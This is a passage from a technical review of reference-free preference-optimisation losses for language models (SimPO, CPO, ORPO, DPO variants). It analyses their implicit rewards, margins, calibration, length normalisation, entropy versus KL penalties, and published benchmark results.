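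P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( α log π*(y1) − α log π*(y2) )

Fitting this formula to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the shortened loss, which is also the Soft Preference Learning loss when the reference has zero weight.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If N responses are possible, the KL divergence from the policy π to the uniform distribution is log N − H(π), so adding α times the entropy is the same as subtracting α times this divergence, up to a constant. A uniform reference gives a page of random tokens the same probability as a sensible page of equal length, so the exact optimum would have the gibberish problem of Xiao and colleagues' entropy experiments. Training can avoid this by stopping far short of the optimum, as it can with Soft Preference Learning.

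Xu and colleagues instead justify the loss as an approximation to DPO. They prove that if the reference were an ideal policy, one that generates responses as often as they appear among the preferred data, the shortened loss would be an upper bound on DPO's loss plus a constant. But the two losses have their minima at different points. On the two-answer prompt where 70% of people prefer A, the ideal policy would generate A 70% of the time. DPO with that policy as its reference and β = 1 has its minimum at a choice share of 84.5%, while the shortened loss with α = 1 has its minimum at 70%. The entropy derivation explains the loss better because it identifies the optimum exactly.

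### Where training starts

DPO's policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every fitted preference probability starts at 50%. Without a reference, the probability starts at σ(αΔ), where Δ is the gap in log-probability between the two responses. With α = 0.1, a gap of 40 nats (units of natural logarithm) gives σ(4), or 98%, before any training on preference labels.

Such gaps often come only from a difference in length. If the typical token has a probability of 0.7, adding 112 tokens to a response lowers its log-probability by 40 nats. The initial model then implies that 98% of people prefer the shorter response, although people tend to prefer longer ones. The table compares the two losses on such a pair, with a weight of 0.1 for both.

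| | DPO | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fitted probability that people prefer the longer response | 50% | 1.8% |
| Initial weight of a label for the longer response | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Initial weight of a label for the shorter response | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Rise in the longer response's log-odds needed for a fitted probability of 70% | 8.5 | 48.5 |

At the start of training, labels that favour the longer response have about 55 times the influence of labels that favour the shorter one. Early training therefore mostly makes long responses more probable.

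The starting point does not change where the loss is lowest, so the fitted probabilities still converge to people's preferences under the same conditions as in DPO. In practice, though, training stops before they converge. A DPO model that has learned little about a pair gives an estimate near 50%, whereas a reference-free model gives a confident estimate based on the responses' length and fluency.

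Liu and colleagues tested the plain loss on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with UltraFeedback data. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 7.6 to 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO. The average length of its outputs grew from 205 to 745, about twice the DPO model's 359. The best entropy weight was 100 without the reference and 0.01 with it. They suggest that the higher weight helps prevent degeneration.

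A weight of 100 also means that the loss in effect trains the model to rank responses, not to estimate how many people prefer each one. A gap of only 0.05 nats in favour of the preferred response gives a fitted probability of 99.3%, so the loss almost disappears once that response is slightly more likely. If the other response is more likely, the pair gets nearly full weight. The trained model ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly by its own probabilities, against 60.5% for DPO. Since gaps between texts are usually far larger than 0.05 nats, nearly all of this model's fitted probabilities must have been close to 0 or 1, which would imply an ECE of about 0.30.

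### The likelihood terms in CPO and ORPO

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) is the method of Xu and colleagues, who developed it for machine translation. For each sentence, they had a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model. Two automatic scoring models picked the best of the three as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. A smaller set of pairs had human labels. The loss is

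−log σ( α log π(y⁺) − α log π(y⁻) ) − log π(y⁺)

The last term of the CPO loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. Xu and colleagues derive it from a limit on the KL divergence from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy, with that distribution as the first argument, as in pretraining. CPO therefore removes the pull towards an earlier model but adds a pull towards the preferred responses in the dataset.

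ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) starts from a pretrained model and combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, motivate it with an experiment in which they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too, since nothing in the loss penalised them. ORPO adds a penalty:

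−log P(y⁺) − λ log σ( log( odds(y⁺)/odds(y⁻) ) ), with odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y))

Here P(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The weight λ was 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2.

Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to. This is true only of one-token responses. A 100-token response with P(y) = 0.7 has odds of 2.3 under their definition, but the model generates that exact text with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

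*Rainbow PO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that when P(y⁺) is only slightly larger than P(y⁻), ORPO's penalty behaves like the shortened DPO loss with length normalisation and a weight of 1/(1 − P(y⁻)). The scale of the fitted preference probabilities therefore varies from pair to pair. If P(y⁺) is 5% higher than P(y⁻), the formula inside the penalty gives a fitted probability of 53% when P(y⁻) is 0.6 and 66% when it is 0.9, so the same relative difference counts as a much stronger preference when the text is predictable.

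The likelihood terms also affect calibration. The next table gives the exact minima of the losses on the two-answer prompt, assuming each answer is a single token and 70% of labels favour A. The last column applies each loss's σ formula.

| Loss | A's choice share | Fitted preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened DPO, α = 0.1 | 99.98% | 70% |
| CPO, α = 0.1 | 71.8% | 52.3% |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 67.7% | 81.5% |

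Because A is the preferred response 70% of the time, the likelihood term on its own is lowest when the policy generates A 70% of the time. This term dominates both losses at these settings, so the policy generates A at close to that rate. The preference formula then rescales the policy's log-odds. CPO multiplies them by 0.1, which puts the fitted probability far too close to 50%, and ORPO doubles them, which puts it too far from 50%.

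In this example, CPO and ORPO come closer to preference matching than DPO does at its usual settings, although neither was designed for it. This result depends on the same two answers appearing many times. Real datasets usually contain one preferred text per prompt, so the likelihood term makes the policy more likely to reproduce that text.

### Length normalisation and the target margin in SimPO

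SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, has no likelihood term. It changes the score of a response to α times its average log-probability per token, and it subtracts a constant γ, the target margin:

−log σ( (α/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (α/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in y.

Length normalisation removes much of the starting-point effect. If the typical token in both responses has a probability of 0.7, the responses score equally, whatever their lengths. Differences in fluency still affect the starting preference. With α = 2, a response whose typical token has a probability of 0.8 starts with a 64% fitted preference over one whose typical token has a probability of 0.6.

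Meng and colleagues give two reasons for the length normalisation. With summed log-probabilities, a model must inflate the probability of a long preferred response to score it above a short rejected one, which risks degeneration. In their tests, removing normalisation did more damage than removing the margin. They also argue that the average log-likelihood is close to the quantity that guides generation, while DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model that plays no part in generation. This match is only approximate. Some search methods rank candidate texts by average log-likelihood, but a model that samples its responses generates each one with a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities.

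The margin term pushes the preferred response to score at least γ higher than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues chose α between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6 for their four main training settings. SimPO divides α by response length, so for a 200-token response, α = 2 puts a weight of 0.01 on the total log-probability. This is at the low end of the 0.01 to 0.1 range common in DPO.

Because of this division, a reward difference determines the ratio of the responses' typical token probabilities, not the ratio of their total probabilities. With α = 2 and no margin, a fitted preference probability of 70% for A over B makes A's typical token 1.53 times as likely as B's, whatever the responses' lengths. If both responses are single tokens, the policy chooses A over B 60% of the time. If both are 100 tokens long, the odds are 1.53^100, or about e^42 to 1, so the policy effectively never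 chooses B over A.

### How far the entropy derivation reaches SimPO

Çağatan and Akgün present SimPO as an entropy-regularised method, although they found that the corresponding entropy bonus often failed in online training. Their derivation yields the shortened DPO loss, to which they add length normalisation and the margin as practical modifications. They say that neither follows from the derivation.

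The derivation can be extended to length normalisation by giving each response its own entropy weight, α/|y|. The objective becomes

Σ π(y) ( r(y) − (α/|y|) log π(y) )

As in the derivation of f-DPO's implicit reward, r(y) − (α/|y|)(log π(y) + 1) must be the same for every response at the maximum. The reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses is therefore

(α/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (α/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) + α(1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|)

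SimPO's loss contains the first two terms but not the last, which is a residue. In the ordinary derivation, the entropy weight is constant and the residue is zero.

The residue has little effect when responses are long. With α = 2, it is 0.01 when the two responses have 100 and 200 tokens, which changes a fitted probability of 50% by a quarter of a percentage point. When they have 5 and 10 tokens, it is 0.2, so equal scores would mean that 55% of people prefer the shorter response. The entropy derivation therefore explains SimPO's scores almost exactly for long responses, but only if one accepts an objective that gives variety less weight in long responses than in short ones.

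No choice of entropy weights produces SimPO's margin. Çağatan and Akgün interpret it as a fixed substitute for the reference's log-odds, which DPO subtracts on each pair. As evidence, they plot these log-odds while training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, and the values stay within a narrow range. However, the plotted values are batch averages, which can be stable even when individual pairs differ widely. The researchers also describe the log-odds as typically negative, which would correspond to a negative margin, but SimPO's margin is positive.

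Zhao and colleagues also interpret the margin as a stand-in for a reference policy, partly because adding a margin to DPO only lowered its benchmark scores. This policy would favour the preferred response over the rejected one by the same length-normalised ratio on every pair. With α = 2 and γ = 1.6, it would have to make a typical token in the preferred response 2.2 times as likely as one in the rejected response. No such policy can exist when people disagree about a pair, because it would have to favour A over B for one person's label and B over A for another's. A real reference policy helps one of these labels and hinders the other by the same amount, so its effect cancels out of the fitted probability. The margin's effect doesn't cancel, because it hinders both labels.

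### The margin's effect on fitted preferences

How much the margin distorts the fitted probability follows from the loss. Suppose a share p of people prefer A, and let z be the amount by which A's score exceeds B's. The expected loss is

−p log σ(z − γ) − (1 − p) log σ(−z − γ)

Labels for A push z up with a total weight of p · σ(γ − z), and labels for B push it down with a weight of (1 − p) · σ(γ + z). Setting the two equal and writing u = e^z for the odds implied by the scores gives

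(1 − p)u² + (1 − 2p)e^γ · u − p = 0

With no margin, the positive solution is u = p/(1 − p), so the fitted probability σ(z) = u/(1 + u) equals p. With p = 0.7 and γ = 1, the equation becomes 0.3u² − 1.087u − 0.7 = 0. Its positive solution is u = 4.18, which gives a fitted probability of 81%.

The table shows the same calculation for margins that Meng and colleagues used. They trained a supervised Mistral model with γ = 1.6, a supervised Llama 3 model with γ = 1.0 and Mistral's own instruction-tuned model with γ = 0.3.

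| Target margin γ | 55% prefer A | 70% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 73% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 | 64% | 87% | 98% |

These figures come from calculations that assume unlimited labels and a fully flexible policy, not from measurements of trained models. Even under these ideal conditions, the margin alone makes fitted preferences overconfident. α and the response lengths don't affect this result because they only determine which policy produces a given z.

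The margin also makes it more harmful to have only one label per pair. With one label, the best score difference is infinite with or without a margin, whereas IPO has a finite target. If training stops when a pair's weight has fallen to 0.1, the fitted probability is 90% without a margin and 98% with γ = 1.6.

Meng and colleagues observed that with larger margins, SimPO's scores ranked more held-out pairs correctly, while win rate rose and then fell. They suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping a well-calibrated likelihood, but leave the question to later work. The calculation concerns a narrower kind of calibration, which is how closely the fitted preferences match people's choices. In this sense, ranking can improve while calibration worsens, because the margin exaggerates the majority's preference without reversing it.

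### Which scores can serve as probabilities

For the shortened DPO loss, σ of the score difference estimates the fraction of people who prefer one response to another, if it uses the α from training. The same is true of SimPO without a margin. A flexible policy can represent any Bradley-Terry preferences with length-normalised scores, because adding the same constant to every score can make the probabilities sum to 1 without changing the score differences. The usual conditions on labels and coverage still apply, and a short training run may leave the initial estimates unchanged.

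With a margin, one has to solve the quadratic for p:

p = u(u + e^γ) / (u² + 2e^γ · u + 1)

For u = 4.18 and γ = 1, this returns 70%. It corrects the distortion from the margin but not overconfidence from memorised labels.

The SimPO paper gives the preference probability as σ(z − γ), but this formula fails as a forecast. If 70% of people prefer A and γ = 1.6, the formula implies at the optimum that 58% prefer A and 3% prefer B. The missing 39% could represent ties if labellers were allowed to declare them, but the datasets record a winner for every pair. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call a margin like γ a home advantage. In sport, the home team is known before the match, but SimPO gives the advantage to the rejected response, which nobody knows until the labeller has chosen.

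A more practical approach is to use new labelled pairs to fit a curve that maps score differences to preference probabilities. Temperature scaling is the simplest version, but a single temperature cannot undo a margin exactly. At γ = 1.6, the temperature that corrects an 87% estimate to the true 70% gives an estimate of 83% when the true preference is 90%. For CPO and ORPO, fitting a curve is the only general option, because the balance between the likelihood and preference terms depends on which other responses the dataset contains.

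Any of these scores should be read as choice shares only with care. Suppose two responses have 100 and 200 tokens, and both have a geometric mean token probability of 0.7. SimPO without a margin gives a fitted preference of 50%, but the policy generates the exact text of the shorter response about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as often. The scores also don't measure confidence that an answer is correct, because the labels record what people preferred.

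### Weighting pairs by the strength of preference

In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) propose Diverse Preference Learning, a reference-free method intended to use information about how strong each preference is. They object that ordinary losses treat every pair as a clear win, although GPT-4 gave the two responses equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. The method is unrelated to Soft Preference Learning, which was introduced in a paper with a similar title.

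Their loss has three parts. A likelihood term raises the probability of the preferred response, a comparison term uses ORPO's odds or SimPO's length-normalised score without the margin, and an "unlikelihood" term, −log(1 − π(y⁻)), lowers the probability of the rejected response. As written, the unlikelihood term has almost no effect on long responses, whose probabilities are already close to zero, so the code presumably applies it to individual tokens. For UltraFeedback, the weights depend on GPT-4's scores, which run from 1 to 10:

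| Scores of the two responses | Likelihood | Comparison | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at least 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One at least 7, one from 4 to below 7 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One at least 7, one below 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both from 4 to below 7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| One from 4 to below 7, one below 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both below 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme lets the model learn that both responses to a prompt are good, or that both are bad, which a comparison alone cannot show. Nath and colleagues report that language models and a reward model rated responses from models trained this way above those from SimPO and ORPO.

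The method deals less well with disagreement between people. On UltraFeedback, the strength of a preference comes from a single judge, GPT-4, and a large difference in its scores does not measure how many people would agree. On the summarisation data, Nath and colleagues used annotators' confidence and how much the texts differed, which are also only indirect signs of disagreement.

The weights also do not encode how preferences split between the two responses. As with reliability weights, reducing the comparison weight from 1 to 0.75 only slows learning. Setting it to zero discards the comparison, even for a pair scored 9 and 7. If the true split were known, a loss could use it directly by weighting the two possible labels by their shares. For an even split, that loss would pull the fitted probability to 50%, while Diverse Preference Learning leaves it wherever training on other pairs puts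 it.

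## What explains the results of reference-free methods

The target margin makes SimPO's preference probabilities overconfident even with unlimited labels, yet SimPO models have often scored higher than DPO models on chat benchmarks. There are several possible reasons. SimPO's training score may match the likelihoods used in generation better than DPO's does, or length normalisation may explain the higher scores, with or without a reference. The reference may have supplied only a small margin for each pair, which a constant can replace. The DPO models in the comparisons may have had too large a β. The entropy bonus implicit in the reference-free loss may stabilise training. Finally, low learning rates and responses sampled from the model itself may keep the policy near its starting point without any penalty.

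### Reported gains and savings

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with other direct methods from four starting points. For the two "Base" settings, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraChat with supervised learning, then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs. For the two "Instruct" settings, they started from the developers' instruction-tuned versions and sampled five responses from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt. They used a scoring model to rate the responses, taking the highest-scored as preferred and the lowest-scored as rejected.

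The table gives win rates on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers to 805 questions against its own, and the length-controlled score corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder technical questions and no such correction. AlpacaEval 2 scores below are length-controlled unless otherwise noted.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | ORPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
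|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 25.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in every comparison, although the confidence intervals overlap for Llama-3-Instruct on Arena-Hard. Dropping the reference model cannot fully explain this, because ORPO and CPO also have no reference model and both scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from all four starting points.

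Better preference data narrowed the gap between SimPO and DPO. When Meng and colleagues labelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a stronger scoring model, SimPO's length-corrected win rate was 53.7% and DPO's was 48.2%. Without the correction, both won 47.5% of the time, so SimPO's remaining lead came from its answers being 11% shorter.

SimPO also cut run time by roughly 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10%, compared with a standard DPO implementation. DPO can also save this memory by running the reference model separately from training, though Meng and colleagues note that this is not standard practice.

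Nearly all the evidence on why SimPO does well consists of win rates like these, which do not measure calibration. A win rate depends only on the text a policy generates, whereas a fitted preference probability also depends on the formula that converts log-probabilities into preferences. Two losses could therefore produce the same policy and the same win rate while one implies a 70% preference and the other 87%. Some studies also report ranking accuracy, but this measures only which response scores higher.

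### How much better tuning of DPO explains

Two well-known DPO models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, were trained with β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues, studying reference policies, tested smaller values on the supervised versions of both models, training for three passes over UltraFeedback. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability.

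| β | Mistral-7B: score | Pairs ranked correctly | Tulu-2-7B: score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Both models did best with β well below 0.1, but the useful range was narrow, and at 0.01 Tulu already scored below its starting point. The implicit reward ranked 72% to 78% of pairs correctly at every β, which fits the theory that β drops out of the fitted preferences.

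The sensitivity to β seems to come from a small number of tokens. As β fell, a few tokens lost probability, some by a factor of about 22,000 on average. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most, so models with a small β generally wrote longer answers. The KL term limits the divergence of whole responses, which still allows extreme changes at individual tokens.

Tuning β was enough to reverse the published ranking of ORPO above DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 14.03 at β = 0.1 and 16.25 at β = 0.01, while ORPO had scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard and did not tune ORPO, so the comparison is now biased towards DPO.

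A large β explains SimPO's lead less well. Meng and colleagues included 0.01 in their search for DPO's best β, and their DPO score of 15.1 from Mistral-Base is close to the 16.25 that Liu and colleagues reached from a similar model. SimPO scored 21.5. However, Meng and colleagues searched up to twelve combinations for SimPO (two weights and six margins) and only three values of β for DPO, so SimPO had more chances of a lucky run.

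The number of passes over the data also matters. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses and evaluated the results on the AlpacaEval 2 questions, with both GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as judges.

| Method and passes | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | GPT-4 judge, raw | Llama judge, length-controlled | Llama judge, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
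| DPO, 1 pass | 37.95 | 37.36 | 55.46 | 54.03 |
| SimPO, 1 pass | 47.96 | 41.17 | 61.94 | 54.22 |
| DPO, 3 passes | 43.65 | 43.94 | 60.13 | 58.20 |
| SimPO, 3 passes | 48.40 | 44.57 | 60.90 | 56.46 |

DPO improved much more than SimPO with extra passes over the training data, though the three-pass runs of both methods also had further tuning. Under the GPT-4 judge, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO fell from 10 points to about 5. Under the Llama judge, it fell from 6.5 points to less than 1, and DPO moved ahead on the raw score. ORPO gained nothing from one pass, scoring 22.91 against the starting model's 22.92.

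In the broadest tuned comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski et al. (2025) compared eight direct methods using the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. They removed the likelihood term from ORPO's loss and added a β that scales its log-odds. For each method they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they repeated the main comparison with Mistral 7B. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

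Gorbatovski and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a loss used DPO's ratio to the reference or ORPO's odds. The larger difference was between pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between two scores, and pointwise losses, which separately push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. DPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while Cal-DPO is pointwise. The researchers attribute the difference to prompt-specific biases. If a prompt raises both responses' scores equally, the increase cancels in a pairwise loss but still affects a pointwise one.

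These results conflict with Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which SimPO kept its lead after tuning. The training data may partly explain the conflict, since Zhao and colleagues used responses sampled from the model, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used UltraFeedback in their main chat experiments. But SimPO also led in Meng and colleagues' Base settings, which used UltraFeedback. Better tuning of DPO clearly removes some of SimPO's advantage, but whether it removes all of it seems to depend on the model and the judge.

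### Generation likelihood and length normalisation

Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy gave the rejected response the higher average log-likelihood. SimPO trains on the average log-likelihood, so this mismatch cannot occur. Meng and colleagues suggest this is one reason SimPO generates better text.

Their ablations can test this because they remove or add one component at a time. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score.

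| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 / 9.4 | 19.1 / 16.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 / 15.2 | 21.7 / 15.6 |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2 / 10.3 | 23.0 / 14.7 |

Matching the training score to generation is neither sufficient for good results nor always necessary. Without length normalisation, SimPO scores a response by its total log-likelihood, which determines how often the model samples that response. This score matches generation exactly, yet the model did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from both starting points. In Liu and colleagues' tests of β, the Mistral model that ranked the most pairs correctly by its own probabilities had the lowest score of any DPO run. DPO with length normalisation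 nearly equalled SimPO from Mistral-Base, even though its training score does not match generation.

Length normalisation has stronger support. Without it, SimPO models wrote long, repetitive text. Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a response's average log-likelihood and its length, which was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because a long response also has a low probability under the reference model, so dividing by that probability removes part of the effect of length.

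With Mistral-Base, adding length normalisation to DPO while keeping the reference model raised its score from 15.1 to 21.0, which is nearly all of SimPO's gain over DPO. With Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO's score by 5 points. Meng and colleagues point out that preferred and rejected responses differ more in length in the Base data than in the Instruct data.

That explains why normalisation did not help in the Instruct setting, but not why it lowered the score. When both responses have n tokens, length-normalised DPO with a weight of 2 is ordinary DPO with β = 2/n, so the only change is that β varies between pairs, from 0.02 for responses of 100 tokens to 0.005 for responses of 400. Scores depended sharply on β in Liu and colleagues' tests, so this variation could account for the lower score. A test of length normalisation therefore also partly tests the effect of changing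 β.

Zhao and colleagues did find that length normalisation helped with self-sampled responses. It raised their DPO score from 41.88 to 44.27 under the GPT-4 judge and from 57.78 to 61.37 under the Llama judge. The raw GPT-4 score barely changed, while the average answer became 10% shorter. Normalisation may therefore have made the answers more concise without improving them in other ways.

RainbowPO combines length normalisation with two other changes: mixing the reference with a constant margin, and scaling each pair's score gap according to the reference's uncertainty about the two texts. The full method scored 51.66. Removing length normalisation lowered the score to 45.68, a larger drop than removing either of the other components. All these tests used one starting model, but together with the Mistral-Base result they suggest that length normalisation accounts for much of SimPO's gain,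 and that developers can get this benefit without giving up the reference.

### The reference as a margin

Çağatan and Akgün propose that SimPO's margin is a fixed substitute for the reference model's log-odds. If so, a constant should work as well as a reference model in offline training, which uses a fixed dataset.

The ablations in the table above include a fair test of this idea, because three of the losses use length normalisation and differ mainly in what they subtract from the score gap. Starting from Mistral-Base, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 16.8 with nothing subtracted, 21.0 with the reference's log-odds subtracted, and 21.5 with a constant subtracted instead. Starting from Mistral-Instruct, the scores were 30.9, 21.7 and 32.1 in the same order, so subtracting the reference's log-odds lowered the score. Part of that drop may be due to other settings that suited some losses better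 than others.

Adding a constant margin to DPO does not help, as Zhao and colleagues also found. It left the Mistral-Base score almost unchanged and lowered the Mistral-Instruct score by 4 points. These results fit the proposal that the reference already acts as a margin, since a second margin should then be redundant. They also fit a simpler account in which margins help DPO little for some other reason.

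Zhao and colleagues then tried using both at once. Their loss subtracts

m × (the reference's length-normalised score gap) + (1 − m) × γ

from the policy's length-normalised score gap. Setting m = 1 gives DPO with length normalisation, and m = 0 gives SimPO. They report that a value in between did better than either extreme, and mixing raised the score of length-normalised DPO from 44.27 to 47.45. A better learning-rate schedule brought this to 48.52. But their best-tuned SimPO model scored 48.40 without using the reference at all. In the full RainbowPO method, going back from the mixture to the ordinary reference cost 1.1 points under the GPT-4 judge and gained 0.7 under the Llama judge. On this model, the reference's information about individual pairs seems to have added very little to what a constant provides.

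Experiments with other references show that this information can matter. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual reference, a copy of the starting model, with a stronger model. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of β.

| Reference model | Score when training Mistral-7B | Score when training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
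| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Exchanging one reference for another moved the scores here by up to 5 points. They should hardly have changed if a reference were only a small, nearly constant margin. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference helps when it resembles the model being trained, since both Mistral models share a base model and Tulu 2 comes from the Llama family.

Part of the gain may come from imitating the reference. DPO's optimal policy is the reference reweighted by the rewards, so a policy that starts from a different model moves towards the reference as it trains. Mistral-7B reached 20.25 at β = 1, where the reference has a strong influence, using a reference that scores 20.55. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, the policy has nothing new to imitate, and a constant is more likely to work in the reference's place. The narrow range of margins that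 Çağatan and Akgün plotted came from this case.

### Entropy and KL penalties in online training

The reference-free loss corresponds to an objective with an entropy bonus, so the bonus might keep training stable. Çağatan and Akgün tested this in online training, where a policy learns from responses it generates as it trains. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged their summaries against the dataset's reference summaries.

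One set of runs had the usual KL penalty, with β = 0.05. The other replaced it with a length-normalised entropy bonus, which adds −(c/|y|) log π(y) to the reward of each response. The values of c ranged from 0.01 to 0.5.

| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | stable | over-optimised | stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | stable | over-optimised | over-optimised |
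| Pythia 6.9B | stable | over-optimised | stable |

The 2.8B model over-optimised even at half the lower learning rate, and no setting of c improved on its supervised starting point. The 1B model did improve at 10⁻⁷, but about as much without the entropy bonus (c = 0). The low learning rate had stabilised training, and the bonus had not contributed. The bonus shrank over time in the stable runs and grew in the over-optimised ones.

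The KL penalty resists drift because it is zero when the policy equals the reference and increases as the policy moves away. An entropy bonus is highest when all strings are equally likely, so it does not depend on the starting model. Suppose the policy begins to write strange 40-token summaries that the reward model overrates. The policy typically gives each token in such a summary a probability of 0.3, while the reference gives it 0.05. In an ordinary summary, both models typically give each token a probability of 0.7.

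| | Ordinary summary | Strange summary |
|---|---|---|
| KL term, β = 0.05 | 0 | −3.58 |
| Entropy bonus, c = 0.5 | +0.18 | +0.60 |

The KL term lowers the reward of the strange summary by 3.58, and the deduction grows if the policy makes that summary more likely. The entropy bonus raises its reward, because the policy still gives it a lower probability than an ordinary summary. If the policy gave almost all its probability to a single summary, the bonus for that summary would fall to nearly zero, so the bonus discourages collapse onto one response. It does not discourage the policy from moving towards text that the reference model is very unlikely to generate.

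To test whether the entropy term caused the failure, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that training penalised entropy. With everything else unchanged, the 1B model trained stably at 10⁻⁶ when c was 0.05 or 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL run's. No value of c gave a stable improvement for the 2.8B model. The entropy term therefore seems to have contributed to the smallest model's failure, but penalising entropy is not a general remedy.

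The distance the policy moved from one update to the next kept growing in the entropy runs and stayed bounded in the KL runs. Tightening the algorithm's own limit on each update, from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, did not stop the 2.8B model from failing.

Each configuration had only one random seed. This is a serious limitation, as the middle-sized model may have done worse than both the smaller and the larger one by chance. The bonus was also weak. For a 50-token summary, c = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.01 on the log-probability, a fifth of the weight in the KL penalty. A much stronger bonus might behave differently, but the weak bonus is unlikely to have been the problem, since Xiao and colleagues got gibberish with an entropy weight of 1.

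SimPO avoids most of this danger because it trains on a fixed set of responses. Strange text that scores well with a reward model never enters the loss, so the loss doesn't directly push the policy to produce it. But entropy does not seem to stabilise training reliably offline either. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the plain reference-free loss, it gave the end-of-response token more extreme probabilities than a DPO-trained model did. Yet those probabilities differed less between preferred and rejected responses, and the model's answers became much longer.

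### Staying close without a penalty

A policy can stay close to its starting model without a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence between SimPO's policy and the starting model was reasonably small on preferred responses from held-out data. They attribute this to low learning rates, varied training data and the tendency of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew.

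The learning rate matters. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three rates, using the data with the stronger labels, and tested the resulting models on school mathematics and general knowledge as well as chat.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

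SimPO's best chat score on this model came from a run that had lost 21 points in mathematics. At lower learning rates the model kept its other abilities, but its chat score was below the 48.2 that DPO reached with the same labels. A low learning rate can therefore explain why SimPO does not degenerate, but not the score of 53.7.

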